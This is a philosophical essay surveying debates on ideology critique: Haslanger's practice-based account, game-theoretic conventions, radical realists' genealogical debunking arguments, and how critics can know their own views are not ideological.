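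Haslanger also suggests that the parents look for common ground. Perhaps they and their daughter agree that no one should dread going to school because of her weight. If that shared view justifies their objection to crop-tops, the daughter owes them an answer. But parents can use the same method when they are in the wrong. Haslanger imagines a daughter who wants to take a girl to the school dance. If the whole family agrees that nobody should embarrass Grandmother, the parents have common ground for forbidding it. In 2007 Haslanger thought that acceptable common ground would have to meet conditions, such as the absence of coercion, but she left open what those conditions should be.

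### Why a good argument may change little

Suppose you have promised to drive a friend to the airport early on Sunday, and you wake up tired. If you have learned how promising works, you get up without weighing your tiredness against your friend's convenience, because being tired is no excuse for breaking a promise. Haslanger thinks that social practices generally shape what people treat as a reason. In another of her examples, a woman called Akna performs a ritual with maize because that is how one worships. She may also believe that the ritual brings good fortune, but worship would still be her reason for performing it if someone proved that it doesn't.

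Haslanger concludes that arguing with people about a single act is often useless. They may offer a justification when challenged, but if they thought of it only after learning the practice, refuting it will not make them stop.

People can also argue about a practice as a whole, such as whether a promise made under threat should count. Haslanger thinks such arguments are useful, especially with lawyers and legislators, who can change other people's incentives. She worries that debate will otherwise stay within the terms set by the ideology. For example, the parents and daughter could discuss whether a particular top is cute without ever asking why girls should have to be cute.

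She therefore wants social movements to change the concepts too. Her examples include calling racial profiling "racial targeting" and describing meat as the flesh of tortured animals. "Profiling" sounds like a technique for finding criminals, whereas "targeting" draws attention to the people the police stop. But giving something a new description doesn't show that the description is accurate. A dairy that prints a smiling cow on its cartons also changes how people see milk, and we have to find out how the cow lived to choose between the dairy's picture and the activist's. Haslanger accepts that disrupting old concepts may not produce better ones.

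New experiences can have a similar effect. Women with both a job and a family move daily between places with different expectations, and Haslanger thinks this helps them criticise each. They are used to an explicit division of tasks at work, and may wonder why they don't have one at home. They may also wonder why an employer can't rearrange the day when a child is ill, as they do at home.

Critics can also try to change the material conditions. Haslanger gives the example of the standard keyboard. People keep buying it because they learned to type on it, and their children then learn on it too. A school could interrupt the loop between clothes and popularity by requiring a uniform, without convincing anyone first, but the pupils might start to judge one another by their shoes. Haslanger expects mixed results when institutions change and the culture doesn't.

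### A moral standard

Haslanger uses the example of a city with money for six swimming pools to show how much a verdict of injustice can depend on circumstances. Spacing the pools evenly would be unfair if most people lived in crowded housing projects in the south-east and much of the north consisted of large houses with private pools, because it would give more to people who already have plenty. The same rule could be fair in another city, so a critic who examines only the rule and the beliefs behind it can't tell whether it is unjust.

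By Haslanger's definition, critics have to make a judgement about justice before they can call anything ideology. They therefore need to know what is just, and in her 2023 article she defends the view that there are moral facts about freedom, equality and justice, which people can know. The German sociologist Andreas Reckwitz fears that such commitments put research in a "straitjacket", because theorists will look for whatever suits their own standards.

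In reply, Haslanger uses an argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Medical researchers have the concept of a pathogen because they want people to be healthy. The concept may pick out nothing of special interest to a biologist. But wanting people to be healthy doesn't tell researchers which bacteria cause disease. Similarly, someone who cares about equality will ask why women do most of the world's care work, but will still need evidence to find the answer.

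This is a good answer to the charge that moral commitments determine the results in advance, but it helps less when people disagree about those commitments. Hardly anyone thinks cholera is good for people, but a devout daughter may well think obeying her father is good for her. Haslanger can say that the daughter is mistaken and give reasons, but the two of them are then having a moral argument.

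The Frankfurt School, as Geuss reads it, criticised ideologies as delusions, so a critic could hope to show the daughter that her outlook failed by her own standards, without first persuading her of a theory of justice. Haslanger gives up this approach. She can't argue that the daughters' obedience is unjust *because* it is ideological, since she has to know that it is unjust before she can call it ideological. Calling it ideological still adds that the injustice persists because people have competently learned the local way of doing things, and that reformers should try to change what they learn.

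Shelby's definition mentions injustice too, but a critic who uses it can also object that a belief is false. If the belief that one race is lazier than another is false, it is false whatever justice requires.

Aytac and Rossi avoid moral premises because power may have shaped them. Haslanger shares some of this worry, but she thinks critics can, under certain conditions, gain a justified standpoint through consciousness raising, in which people come to see their social world in a new way.

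### Could beliefs still be doing the work?

A defender of Shelby might say that there are beliefs behind the housework after all. The couple say they believe in equality, but they may also believe that she is better with the baby, that his job matters more because it pays more, and that visitors will blame her if the kitchen is dirty. These beliefs could explain who does what without appealing to a cultural technē.

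Haslanger doesn't deny that people have such beliefs. Her account has the advantage when the beliefs are true. The woman may really be better with the baby because she stayed at home with him for six months, and visitors may really blame her for the state of the kitchen. A critic who looks only for falsehoods will find nothing to correct, even though the arrangement is unfair.

Shelby's account does better when an unjust practice depends on a false belief. If a manager turns away Black applicants because he thinks they are unreliable, attendance records from his own firm that show he is wrong may be enough to change whom he hires. Haslanger agrees that movements also need to refute false beliefs. How much she and Shelby disagree therefore depends partly on how many unjust practices resemble the couple's and how many resemble the manager's, which is a question for social scientists.

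Haslanger's account also has a drawback. If ideology can include concepts, gestures, habits and rules of thumb, it is easy to find some in any unjust practice, and correspondingly hard to show that it made a difference. To test this, one would need cases in which the meanings changed but the material conditions didn't, or the reverse, and would have to see whether people went on behaving as before.

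### Fashions that nobody likes

The philosopher Kirun Sankaran thinks that a practice may continue even if everyone changes their mind about it. According to Barrett, Sankaran argued in 2020 that the practices Haslanger and others describe are conventions, or Nash equilibria, in which each person does best to conform as long as the others do. Everyone in a community might come to see that its rules about women's chastity are unjust and still follow them, because the first family to stop would suffer for it. Sankaran concludes that critics of ideology misunderstand social change if they ignore these incentives, and are reinventing what social scientists already knew if they take account of them.

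The history of foot-binding in China gives him some support. According to figures that the political scientist Gerry Mackie cites, the practice was still almost universal in Tinghsien, a rural area south of Peking, in 1899 and had disappeared by 1919. It would probably have faded more slowly if it had depended mainly on what each family privately believed, rather than on a convention that families could pledge to abandon together.

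Barrett accepts that conventions create this problem. But critics may change what people want, as the truth about the gunman's bullets did, or what they think is possible. Either change can make an old equilibrium unstable or create a better one.

The girls at the school can show how. Suppose there are 21 of them, and each cares about two things. Fitting in is worth 10 points multiplied by the share of the other girls who dress as she does. Wearing a track suit is worth an extra *c* points, because it is comfortable and she doesn't have to worry about how she looks. If a share *x* of the others wear track suits, she does better in one when

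10*x* + *c* > 10(1 − *x*), which means *x* > ½ − *c*/20.

At first *c* is 2, so a girl will switch only if more than 40 per cent of the other 20 do, which means at least nine. Now suppose that critics convince all the girls that the fashion is bad for them, and *c* rises to 6. If everyone is wearing a crop-top, a girl who conforms gets 10 points and a girl who rebels gets 6, so nobody switches, which is Sankaran's point. But a girl will now switch if only five others do, instead of nine. In Barrett's terms, the criticism has shrunk the old equilibrium's "basin of attraction", so it takes fewer people to dislodge it.

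The change can be larger if the girls differ. Suppose the critics affect five of them more strongly, raising their *c* to 12. These five will wear track suits even if nobody else does. The other sixteen then see five track suits, which is just enough for them all to switch without anyone organising it. If the sixteen had still needed to see nine, none of them would have switched.

Sometimes people can change what they do without others joining them. Barrett imagines a wife who stays at home because she believes a job would make her even unhappier than housework does. She reads Betty Friedan, the American feminist who attacked the ideal of the happy housewife, decides her belief is wrong, and finds work. Barrett admits the example is too simple, since her husband and neighbours may put pressure on her, and she may not want to be the only woman in the office. But a few who go first may lead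 others to follow, like the five girls in track suits.

Barrett's other kind of change concerns what people think is possible. Suppose one party wants a welfare bill for a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood, the other wants a tough crime bill, and each would rather pass nothing than the other's bill. Both assume that poverty and crime there result from something fixed in the residents or their culture, so neither considers a bill to improve schools and jobs. If they discovered that the cause was a lack of opportunity, and each ranked that bill second to its own, they would pass it. Politicians already have a way to act together, so they would only need to see the option.

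These examples answer the claim that criticism can never shift a convention. They don't show how often it does, and Barrett doesn't say that they do. They also support Shelby's view more directly than Haslanger's, because Barrett defines ideology as a shared distortion in how people understand society, and the critics in his examples mostly succeed by correcting mistakes, such as the wife's about what would make her happy and the politicians' about the neighbourhood.

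Haslanger can also reply to Sankaran that she never said exposing an ideology is enough. She writes that people have to work together to change a practice, and that Rosa Parks, for all her courage, did not act alone. Her account also adds to what game theorists say. The calculation above assumes that the girls want to fit in and can do so only by dressing alike, but it doesn't explain why clothes decide who fits in at that school. Haslanger's account is about how clothes came to have that role, and a reformer who understood this might try to make them matter less. If fitting in by dress were worth 5 points instead of 10, a girl with *c* at 6 would wear her track suit without waiting for anyone else.

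## Does it discredit a value that the powerful spread it and gain from it?

On Haslanger's account, a critic has to judge an arrangement unjust before calling the outlook behind it ideological. If the listener thinks the arrangement is just, the critic has to start elsewhere, usually with the history of the outlook. For example, fathers taught their daughters to prize obedience, and fathers gain when daughters obey. Many people feel that such a history weakens a value's authority. It is less clear why it should, since people who gain from a claim are sometimes right.

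### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Most people who hold the value hold it because a powerful group taught it to them.
2. The group would have taught it whether or not it was right, because the group gains from it.
3. If a group would have taught a value whether or not it was right, its teaching is no evidence that the value is right.
4. The people who hold the value have no other good basis for it.
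5. So they are not justified in holding it, unless they find a better reason.

Step 1 is a matter for historians and sociologists. It is a weaker claim than the theory Rosen rejects, because the critic only has to show that these teachers spread this value, not that societies produce the values they need.

Showing that someone gained is not enough to support step 2. Dentists gain when people believe that sugar rots teeth, but if they had made it up, researchers with nothing to gain would soon have contradicted them. The critic has to show that no similar check would have stopped the fathers. Step 4 is about particular people, so the argument may succeed against one sister and fail against another.

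Some invented figures show how much the argument takes away. A woman thinks it 50 per cent likely that her rulers' power is rightful, and then hears them teach that it is. Suppose that rightful rulers would teach this with probability 0.95. Rulers with no right to their power would like people to believe it too, so suppose they would teach it with probability 0.90. The probability that her rulers are rightful, given that they say so, is

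(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Their teaching should move her by about one percentage point. If she had assumed that wrongful rulers would rarely dare to make the claim, say with probability 0.10, she would have gone up to about 90 per cent. On learning how readily such rulers make it, she should drop to 51 per cent. She has lost nearly all the support for her belief but learned nothing that counts against it. A neighbour who started at 80 per cent because of other evidence would still be at about 81 per cent.

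She can also go wrong by counting how many people repeat the claim. Suppose a hundred schoolteachers tell her the same thing, and she gives each of them as little weight as she gives the rulers. If she treats them as independent witnesses, her confidence in the claim will rise above 99 per cent. But if they are all reading from the rulers' textbook, it should stay at 51 per cent.

### Good reasons and the reasons people have

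The argument avoids the genetic fallacy by leaving open whether the value is right. Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief ("propositional justification") and basing the belief on those reasons ("doxastic justification"). A juror who votes to convict because he dislikes the defendant's accent lacks doxastic justification, even if he has seen the defendant's fingerprints on the knife. Exposing his motive gives the judge a reason to disregard his vote, and to order a new trial if all twelve jurors voted that way, but it doesn't show that the defendant is innocent.

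Aytac and Rossi rely on this distinction, which they take from J. Adam Carter and Robin McKenna. On this view, someone who believes whatever suits her group isn't responding to the evidence, so even if her group usually happens to be right, she lacks doxastic justification. The people in Rosen's example, who put the sun at the centre in honour of their king, also lack it.

Someone whose reasons turn out to be bad can look for better ones. The daughter who prized obedience because her father told her to may think it over and conclude that families do need someone in charge. But people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. If the judge asks the juror to think again, the juror may well convince himself that the fingerprints had persuaded him all along.

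A belief's origin matters less when people can easily check the belief. If an astrologer says it is raining, people can look out of the window, whether or not astrology is reliable. They can't check by looking whether daughters ought to obey, so the source of that belief matters more.

### Williams's critical theory principle

The English philosopher Bernard Williams used a version of this argument in his account of when a state is legitimate. Prinz and Rossi (2017), in *Political realism as ideology critique*, explain that he started from what he called the first political question, which is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A state that keeps order by terror has answered this question, but to be legitimate it must also offer its subjects a justification that makes sense to them as something more than an assertion of power.

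Subjects might accept a justification merely because the state has drilled it into them. Williams therefore added his "critical theory principle", under which acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance.

Williams saw that it was hard to decide what "produced" means. A state that forces children to go to school teaches them to read, and some of them later read its constitution and approve of it. Coercion is one cause of their approval, but that would be a strange reason to disregard it. Williams suggested that we start from people's present beliefs and imagine them examining those beliefs critically, much as in Geuss's test of reflective unacceptability. The constitution's readers would presumably still approve of it after reflecting that school was compulsory, but people whose only reason for approving was a daily oath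 of loyalty might not.

Williams rejected two simpler tests. One judges a justification only by people's present beliefs, but almost anything would pass it. The other applies a standard from entirely outside their society, but then the principle would add nothing distinctive.

Williams thought the principle mattered because disadvantaged people have an interest in the most basic kind of freedom, not being in someone else's power, especially when they don't recognise that power. Prinz and Rossi object that this brings in a moral ideal, which power may also have shaped. Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, adds that Williams was inconsistent. Williams refused to justify the liberal state by the value of autonomy because the two rose together, but he didn't apply the same doubt to freedom.

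Sleat (2023), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, thinks that this overlooks much of what Williams wrote. Williams also traced how people came to value political liberty, to show that the value survives an honest account of its history. A history can therefore support a value as well as undermine it, and the critic must find out which in each case.

### Judges in their own case

Aytac, Rossi and Prinz are among the political philosophers who call themselves radical realists. Realists, in this sense, refuse to treat politics as a branch of applied ethics. Magaña (2025) describes a growing number of them who want to criticise ideologies only for epistemic flaws, meaning flaws in how people form and support their beliefs. They like to quote Geuss's remark that "ethics is usually dead politics". He meant that what passes for moral common sense today may be the terms that the winners of some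 old conflict imposed on everyone else.

In the fullest version of their argument, Aytac and Rossi imagine a society in which group A has power over group B. A's members come to believe that their position is rightful. Because A is powerful, B's members adopt this belief too, and its popularity helps keep A in power.

One reason to distrust this outlook is what psychologists call politically motivated reasoning. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, summarising decades of research, reports that once a position has become a sign of membership in a group, members tend to interpret all kinds of information to fit it, including expert reports and what they see with their own eyes. A's members are therefore likely to believe in their own right to rule whatever the evidence, and they may do so sincerely.

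The justification is also circular, since people trust A's word that A deserves its power. Some circularity is harmless. We trust our eyesight, for example, even though any check on it relies on our senses at some point. Aytac and Rossi call circularity malignant when there is a reason to distrust the source, and they think motivated reasoning is such a reason here.

B's members also reason in self-serving ways. A weaver may think too highly of weavers, but she has no schools through which to spread her opinion, and the mill owner contradicts her whenever he hears it. A's power spreads A's biased outlook and shields it from challenge, but doesn't cause the bias. Eventually even B's members pass the outlook on, sometimes because they benefit from doing so. Aytac and Rossi think the members of a more equal society would be more likely to catch one another's worst distortions, though they don't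 expect them to agree on the truth.

*Identity-Protective Reasoning* disputes the common assumption that motivated reasoning is bound to be harmful when group identity drives it, and describes it as a possible means of resistance. A weaver who disbelieves a newspaper simply because the mill owner owns it may be wrong to reject its weather forecast but right to reject most of what it prints about the mill. Distrusting outsiders helps the weaver more than the owner, however, because it protects the weaver from propaganda but keeps the owner from finding out that he is mistaken.

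Aytac and Rossi conclude that a critic should debunk an outlook if and only if hierarchical power explains why the outlook is so common and the outlook's persistence helps preserve the social order that depends on that power. Social scientists can establish these two conditions only with some degree of probability. If both hold, people should stop relying on the outlook. They also have some reason, which other reasons may outweigh, to withdraw support from the social order until someone justifies it better.

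As stated, the conditions cover too much. Suppose most people believe that officials counted the last election honestly, because an official commission told them so, and that this belief helps the government stay in office. The belief may still be well founded if observers from every party watched the count. Their presence would make it hard for the commission to call a crooked count honest, so its word is good evidence. The critic should therefore also have to show that those in power kept others from testing the outlook. Aytac and Rossi already stress the harm of such shielding, so they could easily accept this amendment.

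### Fathers of the nation

The main example is neopatriarchy, a term some social scientists use for a mixture of modern government and old family hierarchies in the Middle East and North Africa. States there have given women public schooling, government jobs and the vote, but have kept family laws that bind them to male relatives. The old also have authority over the young. In return, family and religious networks look after members who comply, which matters a great deal where jobs are insecure.

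Political leaders use the language of the family. Aytac and Rossi cite Ugur-Cinar's study of speeches by Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, which found that he often presented himself as a father to the nation. He portrayed protesters as unruly women and youngsters who did not respect their proper roles.

Aytac and Rossi think that in this case power justifies itself in both the state and the family. The state helps sustain patriarchal norms by maintaining conservative family laws and keeping feminist demands off the agenda, and its leaders then appeal to those norms to justify their rule. Within the family, older men raise children to respect older men, then point to that respect as the basis of their authority. A president who speaks as a father relies on the same learned respect.

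Erdoğan's speeches show what he appealed to, but not how many people accept his rule because of it. Aytac and Rossi cite research suggesting that parents pass on their ideas about gender roles, but egalitarian parents pass on theirs too. Aytac and Rossi also acknowledge that the state may not be the only thing sustaining the norms.

They accept that every society has to pass on its norms and that this takes some hierarchy, but they object that power holders tend to impose more than is necessary. They don't claim to know how much is necessary, and the idea of surplus domination had the same problem. However, they only need to compare hierarchies. The steeper a hierarchy is, the more the people at the top stand to lose, and the more likely they are to exaggerate how badly everyone needs it. If less hierarchical families nearby also raise children successfully, we have reason to doubt a father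 who says his family could not function without his authority.

Sleat summarises a similar argument about private property by Rossi and Carlo Argenton. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick begin from the common conviction that people have a right to what they own. Rossi and Argenton use historical anthropology to argue that states and their elites produced this conviction, and that it should therefore play no part in arguments about whether a state is legitimate. This case is less clear-cut than neopatriarchy, because Nozick used the conviction to limit what states may do, which suggests that a belief rulers spread for their own benefit may later give their subjects an argument against them.

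### Can critics do without moral premises?

The radical realists offer their approach as an alternative to Haslanger's, which depends on knowing what is just. She thinks social movements are one source of that knowledge, because people who live under a practice often see best what is wrong with it. Aytac and Rossi object that movements have hierarchies too. For example, the leaders of an antiracist movement may be well off and overlook class. Liberal and radical feminists each think their own side is the emancipatory one, so a theorist who follows "the movement" has to take sides or ignore the dispute. In neopatriarchal societies, liberal, nationalist, socialist and Islamic feminists may campaign together while disagreeing about the family.

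Their other objection concerns Haslanger's view that people can know basic moral truths if conditions are good enough. Workers who already know that exploitation is wrong need only learn how wage labour exploits them to conclude for themselves that wage labour is wrong, so the critic's moral claims would be redundant. If the critic insists that the workers need moral guidance even when they have all the facts, it is hard to see why she trusted their experience as a source of moral knowledge.

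This shows that critics may not need to preach, but the workers' conclusion still depends on the moral premise that exploitation is wrong, whoever supplies it. The objection about movements is more serious, because it gives everyone a reason to examine their moral convictions before relying on them.

Haslanger could also say that an ideology sometimes supplies the concepts people think with, in which case there may be no mistaken belief to debunk. Aytac and Rossi answer with an example from the political theorist Carole Pateman. Social contract theorists described a public world of free individuals and treated the home as "private", meaning politically irrelevant. Pateman used textual and historical evidence to argue that this distinction reflected men's power and obscured women's subjection at home. Hostility to patriarchy presumably led her to the subject, but according to Aytac and Rossi,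 a reader who doesn't share that hostility can still see that the men who drew this distinction were judges in their own case.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues in *Debunking Concepts* (2023) that a critic can debunk a concept without debunking any particular belief, but he thinks some of this debunking is ethical rather than epistemic. For example, a policeman who declines to enter a house because a beating there is a "private" matter may be using the word as everyone around him does. The word's history may lead us to ask what it is for, but our main objection is moral, because using the word this way leaves a woman without help.

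### Teachers, doctors and landlords

Anyone who distrusts what the powerful teach has to explain why schools are not equally suspect. Aytac and Rossi answer that a mathematics teacher may have a motivated belief that she deserves her authority, but Pythagoras's theorem has nothing to do with her authority. She can also prove the theorem, and a pupil who follows the proof no longer has to take her word for it. They add that a pupil who believes the theorem mainly because she said so hasn't really grasped it. That is true, but he may still be justified in believing it, just as most people know the distance to the sun only because someone told them.

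They treat medicine similarly. Patients can't check a doctor's reasoning, but they can compare her results with those of a faith healer, and most of what doctors know isn't about why people should defer to them. But some of their claims are, such as the claim that only licensed doctors should prescribe drugs. Doctors gain from this claim and have the means to spread it. The argument gives patients a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from doctors' associations, such as what happened in places that let nurses prescribe.

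Another objection is that the radical realists have hidden a dislike of inequality inside their theory of knowledge. Aytac and Rossi reply that they object only to what unequal power does to people's beliefs. They accept that values influence which questions researchers ask and how much evidence they demand, but deny that values can count as evidence for an answer. They also accept that power may have shaped our standards of evidence, but argue that it has shaped morality more, because rules about duty and obedience do more to maintain a social order than rules about evidence do. That argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference. Sleat points out that what counts as a fact is often a political question, as when people denied Barack Obama's right to be president by claiming that he was born abroad.

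In *Ideology and Suffering*, Ulrich (2025) compares the radical realists with Adorno and finds that they struggle to account for the interests that prompt and guide their criticism. The radical realists could reply, as they do about Pateman, that a scholar's motives for asking a question don't affect whether her answer is right. But many self-serving beliefs do little harm. For example, a chess club may overrate its president because he writes its newsletter. If we think neopatriarchy deserves more attention than that, it is presumably because it does people more harm.

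Ulrich also argues that the radical realists have difficulty with one of the worst features of ideologies, their abuse of moral concepts to justify senseless suffering. Normative Orders (2025), the research centre that announced his article, lists fascist propaganda, neoliberal ideas of freedom and exploitative practices in the American housing market among his examples. Suppose a landlord tells a family he is evicting that evictions are unavoidable in a free society. A radical realist can ask who spread this idea of freedom and who gains from it. But to say that the landlord is misusing the idea, a critic needs some view of what freedom is and why it matters. Ulrich wants critics to rescue morality from moralism, whereas the radical realists would rather set morality aside.

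Aytac and Rossi might answer that they leave such matters to other kinds of political theory, with which they propose a division of labour. They say that debunking an outlook doesn't settle whether the arrangement it supports is legitimate. This is a reasonable answer, but then the family can use their method to show that the landlord's justification is poor, but not that he has wronged them.

### Is suspicion enough?

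Sleat, a realist himself, thinks the radical realists move too quickly from suspecting a belief to calling it unjustified. Rulers who have an interest in a belief don't always reason badly about it. A king may want his people to be prosperous, say that they are, and have counted the harvest correctly. A ruler's interest in a belief gives us grounds for suspicion, but Sleat finds it unclear what follows from suspicion alone.

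Rossi replies by appealing to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If we have good reason to think that a process often produces false beliefs, we lose our justification for all the beliefs it produces, including those that happen to be true. Rossi prefers Juan Comesaña's version, which also requires the believer to have supporting evidence. This requirement makes his view compatible with the earlier claim that people who ignore the evidence are unjustified even when their method happens to work.

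The stronger a suspicion is, the more it should weaken a belief. In the earlier example, the rulers' claim left the woman 90 per cent confident if wrongful rulers would rarely dare to make it, and 51 per cent confident if they would nearly always make it. If she merely suspects them and thinks these two possibilities equally likely, the probability that wrongful rulers would make the claim is 0.50, and hearing it should leave her about 66 per cent confident. Her unproved suspicion removes much of the support that the claim would otherwise give her belief, but not all of it.

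Sleat also argues that accusing people of motivated reasoning implies that they are wrong. When parents won't believe that their child takes drugs, we say they are deceiving themselves because the evidence shows that the child does. Likewise, a critic who attributes motivated reasoning to Turkish leaders would have to show that they were wrong to call the protesters unruly women and explain what evidence they misread. Sleat doubts that anyone can do this, since there is no agreement on what counts as evidence for such judgements.

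His claim about self-deception seems too strong. Suppose the child is innocent, but the parents would have believed this whatever the police found in the bedroom. Their belief is true but still wishful thinking. We could discover this by watching how they respond to evidence against the child, even if we didn't know whether the child took drugs. Sleat's doubt is more persuasive about values, because people disagree about what would count as evidence against the view that the young should respect their elders.

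Every ruling group gains from the outlook that justifies its rule, so Sleat expects the radical realists to condemn the justifications of all hierarchies. Rossi largely accepts this. He sees nothing implausible in a general argument against hierarchies, as long as other considerations can outweigh it, and he thinks the disagreement is political. Still, the method would be of little use if it treated all hierarchies alike. The belief that a ship needs a captain benefits captains, but sailors can judge it by their own experience of storms, which captains can't control.

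The philosopher Rebecca Clark describes a dilemma for critics of ideology. If people may keep a belief whenever they can point to some other justification for it, the critic will hardly ever succeed, because another justification is nearly always available, but if a single bad reason is enough to discredit a belief, people will have to abandon many true ones. Rossi replies that real cases rarely involve a person with ninety-nine good reasons for a belief and one bad one. He thinks good reasons do little to explain why so many people accept the usual justifications of the social order.

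Whether he is right is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies. A farmer may believe in private property both because school taught her to and because she has seen a shared tractor rust in a field. If we discount what school taught her, she still has the evidence of the tractor. That evidence may be enough to support private ownership of farm machinery, but it supports a family's ownership of half the county much less.

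Rossi suggests that the history of an outlook can also be evidence about who has power, whether or not the outlook is justified, because it shows who was able to spread it. He thinks that the ideal of the family with a male breadwinner survives in some countries although few households can now live on one wage, which suggests that it is left over from an older order. The idea that workers should manage themselves like small businesses began with a few economists and think tanks and then spread widely, which suggests that a group is gaining power. Even if Rosen is right that such ideas don't keep anyone obedient, they would still be evidence about power.

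### What if there are no moral truths?

On Rossi's account, a process is reliable if it usually leads to true beliefs. This standard makes sense for the belief that fathers put their families first. It makes sense for the value that daughters ought to obey only if there is a truth about what daughters ought to do, and many philosophers deny that there are any such truths. If they are right, the father's teaching is unreliable, but so is everyone else's, including that of the daughter's friends and her philosophy professor. The charge of unreliability would then apply equally to all values, including opposition to hierarchy, and would give her no particular reason to give up obedience.

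Rossi says a reliabilist can challenge a belief's justification without directly challenging its truth. That helps with beliefs that make themselves true, such as the one that leads families to school only their sons. It doesn't help here, because he still defines justification by how often the process that produces a belief leads to truth.

One solution is to accept, as Haslanger does, that moral truths exist. The critic doesn't have to know any of them already to tell that a way of forming values is unreliable, just as we can see that a clock has stopped without knowing the time, because its hands don't move. In the same way, a critic can show that fathers teach obedience in good times and bad, to clever daughters and foolish ones, and whether or not it makes anyone happy. The comparison only works if there are moral truths, as there is a correct time, so it won't persuade someone who thinks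 there are none.

The radical realists probably have a stronger case when they criticize the factual beliefs behind a value, such as the belief that families fall apart when nobody is in charge, because these can be false even if there are no moral truths. But some daughters' sense of duty doesn't depend on any factual belief.

Magaña's *Especismo* takes a more cautious approach to a different question, whether we may treat a being better because of its species. The two sides have refined their arguments so far that they risk being left with only conflicting intuitions. Magaña suggests asking how each side formed its intuitions. François Jaquet, for instance, has argued that the belief in human superiority is often a product of motivated reasoning. If so, we should be less confident in it, whatever we think of its content. Magaña thinks such evidence could break a tie between two equally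 good positions, but because exact ties are rare, it will more often make one position somewhat more or less plausible. He wants it to supplement moral argument, and unlike the radical realists he doesn't ask critics to avoid moral premises.

Magaña also uses John Rawls's idea of a considered judgement, one that people make when they are probably using their full capacity for judgement and nothing is distorting it. This gives the critic a standard that doesn't obviously depend on moral truths. A daughter who doubts that moral truths exist may still want her values to survive her own best thinking. If nobody has ever let her hear the case against obedience, she can't know whether her commitment to it would survive. She and the critic may disagree about what distorts a judgement, as Geuss showed in discussing free assent, but both would have a reason to want her to hear the case.

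### Lowly origins

Queloz and Damian Cueni argue in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking* (2019) that Friedrich Nietzsche rejected the idea that lowly origins are enough to discredit a value. Many readers assume that he meant to discredit Christian love when he traced it to hatred and resentment. In Queloz and Cueni's reading, he expected an honest history of any value to reveal origins that his contemporaries would find objectionable. If such origins were enough to discredit a value, no value would survive, and Nietzsche wanted to avoid that result. He thought it was a mistake to assume that good things must have good origins, as people still do if every lowly origin unsettles them.

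The radical realists' argument, in its most careful form, doesn't depend on anyone having low motives. They object that the father would have taught the same thing whether or not it was right, which is different from saying that his motives were low. But the two criticisms are easy to confuse, and much of a debunking story's effect on its audience may come from disgust at the people in it.

In 1215, for example, a group of powerful English barons who wanted to protect themselves from King John forced him to promise that he would imprison no free man without lawful judgement. Their motives don't discredit the rule, because later generations had centuries to argue about it and see how it worked, and they came to value it for reasons unrelated to the barons' interests. Similarly, a daughter who discovers that her father gained from her obedience has learned little about whether she was right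 to value it. She would learn much more from discovering that he had been burning letters from an aunt who left home, because those letters might have given her reasons to question it.

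## How can critics know that their own views are not ideological?

Critics, like the people they criticize, learned from parents, teachers and friends what to be suspicious of. Some critics also earn their living by exposing other people's illusions, so they gain when the public believes it has many. Anyone who distrusts people who judge their own case has to ask whether critics are doing the same.

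Buchanan and Levinson break the problem into three questions. Why does the critic see what most people in her society miss? How can she check that ideology has not distorted her own view? And if ideology has also shaped her society's ideas about good evidence, is there anything left to check her view against? These questions need separate answers. Living abroad can explain why a woman notices customs that her neighbours take for granted, but it doesn't show that she is right to condemn them.

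### Is there a better place to stand?

Lukács thought that the working class was best placed to understand capitalism. In his account, factory owners can't accept a complete understanding of it, because they would then see that it rests on exploitation and cannot last. Workers have no such reason to avoid understanding it. As Rosen summarises the claim, they also stand for the abolition of classes, so Lukács expected their outlook to be free of narrow class interests.

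This might explain why workers would notice exploitation sooner than owners. But a metalworker's interests also conflict with other people's, and he may prefer not to think about the housework others do for him. Lukács also gives little help to a worker who wants to check her own opinions. He imputed class consciousness to workers regardless of what they said, so in practice the privileged view belonged to whoever did the imputing.

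Haslanger agrees that people who live under a practice often know things about it that outsiders don't. But they may know how the practice works without knowing what is wrong with it. A wife, for example, may know exactly how to keep her husband's temper down and regard this as a skill that every good wife needs. Haslanger therefore thinks that bringing more kinds of people into a discussion isn't enough.

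Marxists had traced their opponents' ideas to class position, and Karl Mannheim argued in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) that their opponents could do the same to them. If liberals hold their views because they own property, for example, a lack of property may explain why socialists hold theirs. Mannheim wanted sociologists to examine every outlook in this way, including their own.

Mannheim denied that his claim makes no outlook better than any other, or that the claim itself is merely how things look to a sociologist. He thought that a social position gives people a partial view, and that partial views can correct one another. One of his examples is a peasant's son who moves to the city. While he lived in the village, its way of thinking seemed to him simply how people thought. After he leaves, he can recognise it as rural and compare it with what he hears in the city.

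Mannheim hoped that intellectuals could combine the partial views, because they come from many classes and their education exposes them to conflicting opinions. That was optimistic, because intellectuals have employers and careers, and they can share prejudices that nobody in their circle challenges. In November 1933, months after the Nazis drove Mannheim from his chair in Frankfurt, hundreds of German professors signed a declaration of support for Hitler. The peasant's son is a better model for critics. He noticed the village's assumptions because he had lived in two places, as many people have, but he still has to work out which place is right about any particular matter.

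### Can critics simply give reasons?

Rosen thinks the search for a special vantage point starts from a mistaken picture, in which people see the world only through concepts that collective interests have produced. If that were right, nobody could be objective without somehow escaping those interests. Rosen accepts that interests can distort our thinking, but he denies that concepts distort everything we see, like spectacles we can never take off to inspect.

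He suggests that one way to inspect them is to read authors who lived before an idea became obvious. Someone who thinks of "the economy" as a thing that grows and shrinks may notice this only when she reads merchants who had no such notion. She can then ask whether the notion is mistaken, though noticing it doesn't show that it is. Rosen adds that when neither logic nor evidence settles a question, it is reasonable to ask why people find an idea attractive. Someone whose only reason for a belief is that it cheers him up should distrust it.

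Rosen's critic needs evidence and arguments, like everyone else, and has no guarantee of being right. Rosen complains that Foucault, by contrast, claimed to view systems of thought from outside without justifying that claim. Foucault described thinkers as bound by systems they could not examine, yet wrote as though he could examine those systems himself.

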